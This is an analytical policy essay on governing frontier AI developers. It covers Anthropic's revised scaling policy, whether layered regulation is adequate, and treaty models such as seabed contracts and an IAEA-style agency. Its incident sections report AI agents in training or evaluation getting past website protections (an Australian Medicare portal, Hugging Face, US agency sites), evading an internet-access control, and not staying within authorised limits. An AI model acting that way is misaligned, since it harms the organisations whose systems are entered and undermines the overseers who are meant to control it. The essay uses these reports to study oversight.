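In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to continue training more capable models without the safeguards the policy required for them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

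Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. It also said that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve the strongest security on its own. In place of the old promise, it committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. It also began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

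Chris Painter of the testing group METR told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. Other critics objected that a promise to pause has value only when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise just as pausing was about to become expensive.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was nearly as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having well-funded rivals. The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, in which Anthropic and 15 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

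Nobody had an obvious way to hold Anthropic to its original promise. The company had put the framework that SB 53 requires in a separate document, which the statute would have let it revise anyway if it published its reasons. The FTC would have had to show that the 2023 promise was insincere or that Anthropic was still advertising it. The promise wasn't part of what customers had bought, and nobody had yet suffered an injury they could sue over.

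In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. This could be more valuable than its earlier promise, because the evaluators would notice immediately if the company withdrew their access. But Anthropic could lawfully withdraw this promise too.

### Do enforceable promises become smaller?

Making pledges enforceable may lead companies to promise less. Suppose a developer intends to run a certain test before every release but thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will have to skip one. If breaking a promise to run the test would cost it $100 million in fines and damages, the promise would cost it an average of $5 million a year. A developer that expects only $3 million a year of goodwill from the promise won't make it, even though it would probably have run the test. If the promise were unenforceable, this developer would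 make it, but so would one that did not intend to run the test.

With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation, the same promise would cost the developer only $50,000 a year on average. The developer would still make the promise, but such a small fine would give it little reason to keep its word.

Companies can also protect themselves by adding exceptions to their pledges. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Large developers covered by SB 53 must make some public statement, but they can limit how much they promise.

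Legislators therefore have reason to be careful about penalising companies for exceeding the minimum, which was also the Indiana court's concern. Some unenforceable promises do change how companies act. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's policy. No law required those safeguards, and more cautious lawyers might have advised the company not to put the threshold in writing.

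## Are these layers adequate for frontier developers, or are direct duties needed?

By late 2026 a frontier developer could face American state laws, European inspectors, lawsuits, insurers, large customers, shareholders and its own pledges, all at once. This is layered regulation, in which several routes act on the same company, and the hope is that one layer will catch what another misses. The layers are adequate if, for every serious danger, they can pass five tests between them:

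1. Someone in the chain sees the danger.
2. They can reach the developer, through a law, a contract, a vote or a sale.
3. They want the developer to be safer.
4. They can impose a cost large enough to change what it does.
5. They can do all this before the harm happens.

A route that fails one test doesn't work alone, even if it does well on the others. But two routes can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a government laboratory that can't punish anyone might find a dangerous flaw and report it to a regulator that couldn't have found it but can fine the developer.

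The table applies the tests to each route as it stood in December 2026.

| Route | Sees the danger? | Reaches the developer? | Wants it safer? | Can impose enough cost? | Acts before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence claims between states | Only if a government investigates | No, only its home state | The claimant does | Seldom, without the other state's consent | Possibly, but over years |
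| American state safety laws | Through the developer's reports | Yes | Yes | Hardly: at most $1 million for a first violation | In part, through published plans |
| EU AI Act | Through documents and its own evaluations | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Yes | Yes, up to withdrawal of the model | Often before wide use, but not during training |
| US export controls | Poorly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, within days |
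| Taxes, permits and subsidies | Only what they measure, such as compute | Yes, once a state adopts them | Yes | Yes, at a high enough rate | Yes |
| Government contracts | If officials ask for tests | Yes | Not always: the Pentagon wanted fewer limits | For some developers | Yes |
| Liability | After an accident | Yes, if victims can trace the harm | Victims do | Up to what the developer owns | Only by deterrence |
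| Insurance | Poorly | Only if the developer wants cover | Up to the policy limit | Little, unless cover is compulsory | Yes |
| Customers | Poorly | Yes | Mostly for themselves | Only the largest can | Before they buy |
| Investors | Through company disclosures | Founders can outvote them at Anthropic | Many prefer growth | Little at a rich company | Before they invest |
| Voluntary pledges | Through outside evaluators, if the developer admits them | Yes | As far as the developer chooses | Little | Yes, if the developer keeps them |

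Several routes can seriously harm a developer, but few can reveal in time what it is doing. The EU comes closest to passing all five tests, because its AI Office can evaluate a model and the Commission can remove it from the market. Its main gap is in addressing dangers that arise before a model reaches the EU market.

American export controls, by contrast, took effect within hours in June, but the officials using them had little ability to judge a model. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a release. The staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

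### The Medicare portal

None of the incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe, but they show which tests the layers passed in practice. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past the protections on an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

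The dates below come from documents the Australian government released on 23 November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from newspaper and company accounts collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics service | 0 |
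| By 12 August | OpenAI has a record of it | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces the incident and speaks to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | 97 |
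| October | OpenAI's strategy chief apologises at a parliamentary hearing | More than 100 |

OpenAI found the access while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face breach in July. So for up to 55 days neither the company nor the Australian government knew. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman in early September and says Altman didn't mention the access.

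A fifteen-day reporting rule, like the one in the hypothetical treaty, would have required notice by 27 August if the period had started on 12 August, two weeks before the email was sent. It would have made no difference to the first 55 days, because the company had not yet noticed anything to report. A reporting rule also needs someone competent to receive the report, and Services Australia took 12 days after the email arrived to ask OpenAI a question.

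Australia wanted OpenAI to be safer but had few ways to penalise the company for its mistake. Albanese told Altman that the notice was "unacceptable" and set up a taskforce. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the models had not been told to enter government sites, that the company had handled the incident as a technical matter, and that it should have contacted officials directly. Australia got an apology and a public explanation four months after the models entered the sites.

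The United States did no better at noticing such incidents. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had also entered websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC in the middle of the year. The Commerce Department had stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June, and the SEC regulates what developers tell investors. Görgen adds that the White House accord, signed days after the news, names no public authority to receive incident reports.

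### What made OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first outsider to see the danger, and it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI then restricted its own work several times:

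- On 7 August it paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework (Reuters, August 2026).
- On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains.
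- By 25 September it had decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.
- On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI made the decision itself in every case. Hugging Face's disclosure is the clearest outside cause of the August pause, and it also prompted the review that found the Medicare access. A Senate inquiry into the breach began only in September. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may have influenced OpenAI in August, but so may its staff's alarm, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

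News agencies disagree about what caused OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a control on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press traced it to the discovery that agents had probed American government sites during the summer. Albanese had also made the Medicare case public two days before. OpenAI's internal monitoring worked well if the 20 September incident caused the pause, but if publicity did, OpenAI might have carried on had the earlier incidents stayed secret.

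How the pause ended is also unclear. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 19 November, users had two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI had let in what Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were good enough, so their quality remains uncertain.

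A leading developer stopped much of its work although no law required it to, and supporters of layered regulation could fairly cite this in their favor. But the company also chose what to stop, for how long, and what counted as fixed. A developer with less money or a stronger rival might have chosen differently.

### Layers that fail together

Layers give good protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose five layers each miss half of all serious dangers. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same danger about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

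Now suppose each layer still misses half of them, but every layer relies on the developer to notice the danger and disclose it. Let *h* be the chance that the developer doesn't, and *q* the chance that a layer misses a danger the developer has disclosed. The chance that all *n* layers miss it is

h + (1 − h)·qⁿ

If *h* is 30%, then *q* must be about 29% for each layer to miss half of all dangers. Five layers together then miss 30% of dangers, ten times as many as before. A sixth layer of the same kind would reduce the share missed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. One inspector who found half of all dangers without the developer's help would cut it to 15%.

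These numbers are invented, but the layers do share this weakness. California relies on reports that developers write, investors rely on a prospectus, and insurers and customers rely on answers to questionnaires. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments and the public know little about frontier models beyond what companies "have chosen voluntarily to disclose". She points out that regulators can buy a car and take it apart, but outside researchers cannot reproduce the training of the largest models.

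The problem may get worse as developers use AI to automate their own research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that development could then move too fast for any fixed schedule for revising safety standards, and that only the developers would know. It proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government every quarter, and within four business days of an important change. The information would still come from the developers, although ARI wants the reports to use figures that an auditor can check.

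Money is another reason several layers could fail together. Every route that works through costs assumes that the developer can afford to slow down. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that about 80% of the computing commitments in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus could not be cancelled. A developer has to keep paying for such commitments during a pause. The pause would hurt shareholders, lenders and customers who need the service, so several layers could work against safety at the same time.

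Some sources of information don't depend on the developer, including victims such as Hugging Face, employees who speak out, and government testers. Several proposals try to add more such sources.

Hadfield would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them, and to disclose confidentially how they trained each model and what they know about its risks. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they hire someone without checking that the person may legally work. The government could suspend a model's registration to stop businesses from using it. The information would come from developers, but officials could compare what different companies disclosed. If one company disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not tested for, officials would know to look for it in the rivals' models.

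*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it insures. Developers would put their own money at risk for each other's accidents, so they would have reason to enforce common standards and review each other's incidents. Rival developers have expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they also have a common interest in standards that none of them finds too expensive, and they might share the same blind spots.

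*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Examiners with access to a developer's systems might have noticed in June what OpenAI missed until August. They could also have missed it, but their mistakes would have been partly independent of the company's.

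### Before release and after the weights are public

The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian websites were in training or under evaluation and not yet on any market. Customers therefore had no influence over them, the AI Act was hard to apply, and the Council of Europe's convention largely did not cover them. The same is largely true of powerful models that developers use internally.

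Testing a finished model before release can stop it from reaching the public, but would come too late to prevent an accident during training. An effective duty would have to apply when a developer starts a large training run or first gives a new model access to the internet.

Such a duty may be easier to write than it sounds. The policy analyst Satya Thallam blames the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly on misconfigured test environments, not on models outsmarting their developers, according to Dog Shirt Daily's *Today’s Show Will Be at 10:30 am Eastern Time*. Anthropic's own account supports this for its models, which broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. An inspector can check that a test environment is isolated without being able to predict what the model inside it will do. Thallam proposes mandatory incident reporting, which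 would discourage careless testing but would mostly work after the first failure.

Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Hadfield's off-switch would stop law-abiding businesses from using such a model, but not a criminal who has a copy. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that China's best models were only months behind America's in mid-2026, and that most of them were open-weight. One of them, GLM 5.2, already matched the best of the previous American generation. The article estimates that restricting American models would therefore gain a year at most.

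In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects today's frontier risks to reach open models on ordinary consumer hardware eventually, unless someone intervenes. A duty on five or six companies can delay this, which is useful if hospitals and power companies use the time to improve their defences. A longer delay would require the duty to cover Chinese developers before they publish their weights. None of the American or European layers does this reliably, because a Chinese developer can publish a model without selling anything in either place.

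### The case for relying on layers

These layers don't require agreement between countries. The EU could begin inspecting models in August 2026, and California could pass a law, without the consent of Washington or Beijing. A treaty that depended on both the United States and China might take a decade or never happen. Homeland Security News Wire's *World Roundup Trump’s Axis of Ignorance* summarises the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's argument that cooperation with China on AI control is a fantasy and that the United States should push ahead until it can trust Beijing. Someone who agrees with him about China can still support state laws, liability and independent audits.

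Layers can also work quickly. In June the Commerce Department got safety commitments from Anthropic in 18 days, while the Council of Europe's convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. Layers also allow trial and error. Nobody yet knows which safety rules work, so it is useful for California to try published frameworks while the EU tries inspections, because if one approach fails, the others are still in place.

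A single powerful regulator would also have problems. Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, rejects a pure free market in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, but he thinks the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one licensing body to handle. He also worries that the industry or its opponents could put political pressure on that body, and prefers to have private organisations do much of the checking of safety claims. A bad decision by an international authority would apply everywhere.

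The case is weakest on speed. Officials imposed the June restrictions quickly because they improvised. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, and both companies got their restrictions lifted within weeks through informal talks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. When a government lifts restrictions in private, the next developer does not learn what the standard is, and the government can drop safety conditions without public notice.

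### Direct duties in the home state

A single country could impose a direct duty. The United States could require its developers to submit to inspection, which would cover most frontier companies, but it has chosen not to. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

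The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make such reviews compulsory. Before first releasing a model, a developer would have to give it to the National Security Agency (NSA), along with information about its training and tests. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

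This would pass most of the five tests. A public body would see the model itself, could reach the developer, and could stop a release before anyone was hurt. The deadline sensibly protects against endless delay, but it makes the result depend on whether the NSA has enough experts. The review would also start too late to prevent accidents such as those of June and July.

A bill like this would need Republican votes to pass Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. If they all supported the bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks a strong standalone law is unlikely to win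 that many votes at present, though there are signs of large enough majorities for mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

He notes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. One person can still block a law even when a country has the power and public support to regulate its developers.

### What would an international duty add?

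The best argument for duties under international law is that they would depend less on one government. A home state may be unwilling to regulate its developers because it wants them to win a race, needs their models for its armed forces, or has a new president. If a treaty put duties on the companies themselves and gave an outside body the power to inspect them, those duties would apply even if the home state's legislature never acted.

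Common rules would also make safety cheaper. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $500 million in sales, all of it to its main rival. If a rule made both companies wait a month, neither would lose these sales to the other, so each might support the rule even though it would not wait alone. National law can achieve this among American companies but not between an American company and a Chinese one.

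International inspectors might also be more widely believed, because they would work for everyone. Other countries have little reason to believe an American finding that an American model is safe, particularly if the American government uses the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that trusted and confidential ways to check claims about frontier AI could reduce tension between states and help share the technology's benefits.

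A treaty binds the United States only if the United States consents, so an unwilling home state can prevent the duty from existing. A state that consents can also withdraw later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving. An international duty protects better against a government that loses interest in safety after joining than against one that never wanted it, because withdrawal is public and takes time.

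### Contracts to mine the seabed

International law already has one system in which private companies take on duties directly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) treats minerals on the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind, and allows a company to look for or mine them only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states.

States must first join the treaty. One of them must then sponsor the company, normally the state where the company is incorporated or whose citizens control it. Finally, the company must sign a contract accepting the Authority's rules and control. Because the company has agreed to the duty, it is bound directly, whether or not a treaty alone could bind it.

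An exploration contract usually lasts 15 years and gives the company exclusive rights to an area. In return, the company reports every year on its work and its effects on the environment, and the Authority may inspect the ships and equipment it uses there. The Authority can fine a company that breaks the rules, and it can suspend or end the contract if the violations are serious, persistent and wilful and the company ignores warnings. Either side can take the other to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The sponsoring state is not automatically liable for the company's breaches, but it must supervise the company with due diligence.

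The system depends on the Authority controlling something that the company wants and cannot safely get elsewhere. That control began to weaken in April 2025, when The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the convention, and President Trump had just ordered officials to speed up such permits. The Authority had still not finished its rules for commercial mining, so the company had reason to be impatient. But a contract is a weak restraint if a powerful country outside the treaty will grant the same permission on easier terms.

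An AI authority would start with less to offer than a seabed authority, because a miner needs a particular piece of seabed, while a developer can train a model in its own data centre without anyone's permission. The nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on today's export controls. A developer might then accept inspections by contract in exchange for a reliable supply of chips, and lose that supply if it broke the contract.

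That would meet the fourth test, since few losses would matter more to a frontier developer. But American companies design most of the chips, so the United States would have to agree to let an international body decide who gets them. China might not accept inspections in return for chips if it could soon make its own.

### An agency modelled on nuclear inspections

*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would coordinate enforcement of a few global "red lines", above all against weaponised or uncontainable AI. Industry standards would deal with more ordinary risks, because they can change faster than laws.

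Chesterman draws on the history of nuclear power. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving one international organisation exclusive control over atomic energy, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was based on a more modest bargain in which countries would share the peaceful benefits of the technology and accept checks that they were not using it for weapons. Chesterman thinks full international control of AI would be just as unrealistic, so states would still do most of the enforcing.

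Only states would therefore have to consent to his agency, and they would have to make their developers comply. The agency wouldn't put duties on companies the way a seabed contract does. In the nuclear system, inspectors check a country's nuclear material against its own declarations. If they find a serious breach, the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in 2006.

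Two features of the nuclear inspection system would be serious weaknesses in a similar system for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States and China as nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. Both can also veto any sanctions in the Security Council. An exact copy would subject most countries to thorough inspection, but not the two that matter most for AI. An AI version would need to inspect every large developer on the same terms and have a penalty that no single country could block.

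*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further in that direction. It proposes a treaty that would require audits of any developer training a model above a set amount of compute, covering the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would satisfy the fifth test better than anything in force today, because it would apply before a model is finished.

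Some campaigners want a treaty that stops the most advanced AI work altogether. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* aims to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence under present conditions. It is also an agreement between states, and according to its preamble, its stability depends on the ability to verify that every party complies.

### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

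Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published another proposal in two parts in November 2026. The first, Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The consent of these two governments therefore matters most.

An example shows when such a claim could be true. Suppose a country would gain $4 trillion by racing ahead while its rival held back, but an AI catastrophe would cost it $20 trillion. It should hold back if racing would add more than 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If it thinks racing would add only 5 points, the expected cost is $1 trillion, well below the $4 trillion gain. Restraint is therefore rational only for a government that believes the danger is large, and Kroenig's readers in Washington may not believe that.

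Even a worried government needs to know what its rival is doing. If China is going to race anyway, the United States reduces the danger less and gives up more of its advantage by holding back. Each government may then race because it suspects the other will, although both would prefer that neither did.

Verification could remove that suspicion. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. The checks would then cover the process, where the incidents of 2026 happened, as well as the finished product.

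Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. But more ambitious schemes, such as automatically monitoring what every large data centre is computing, need tools that nobody has yet built or tested thoroughly. An early agreement would probably have to cover things people can already check, such as how many chips a site has, whether auditors have had access, and whether test environments are isolated.

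If one country cheated, the other's most obvious response would be to end its own restraint. That threat might deter a large breach, but it is hard to use against a small one, because carrying it out would restart the race. A government that found one undeclared training run might prefer to overlook it. Smaller penalties, such as withholding chips or banning the developer's models for six months, would be easier to impose.

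Each government would also need power over its own companies. If American inspectors needed a developer's permission to enter an American data centre, the US government could hardly promise China that anyone would check what was happening inside.
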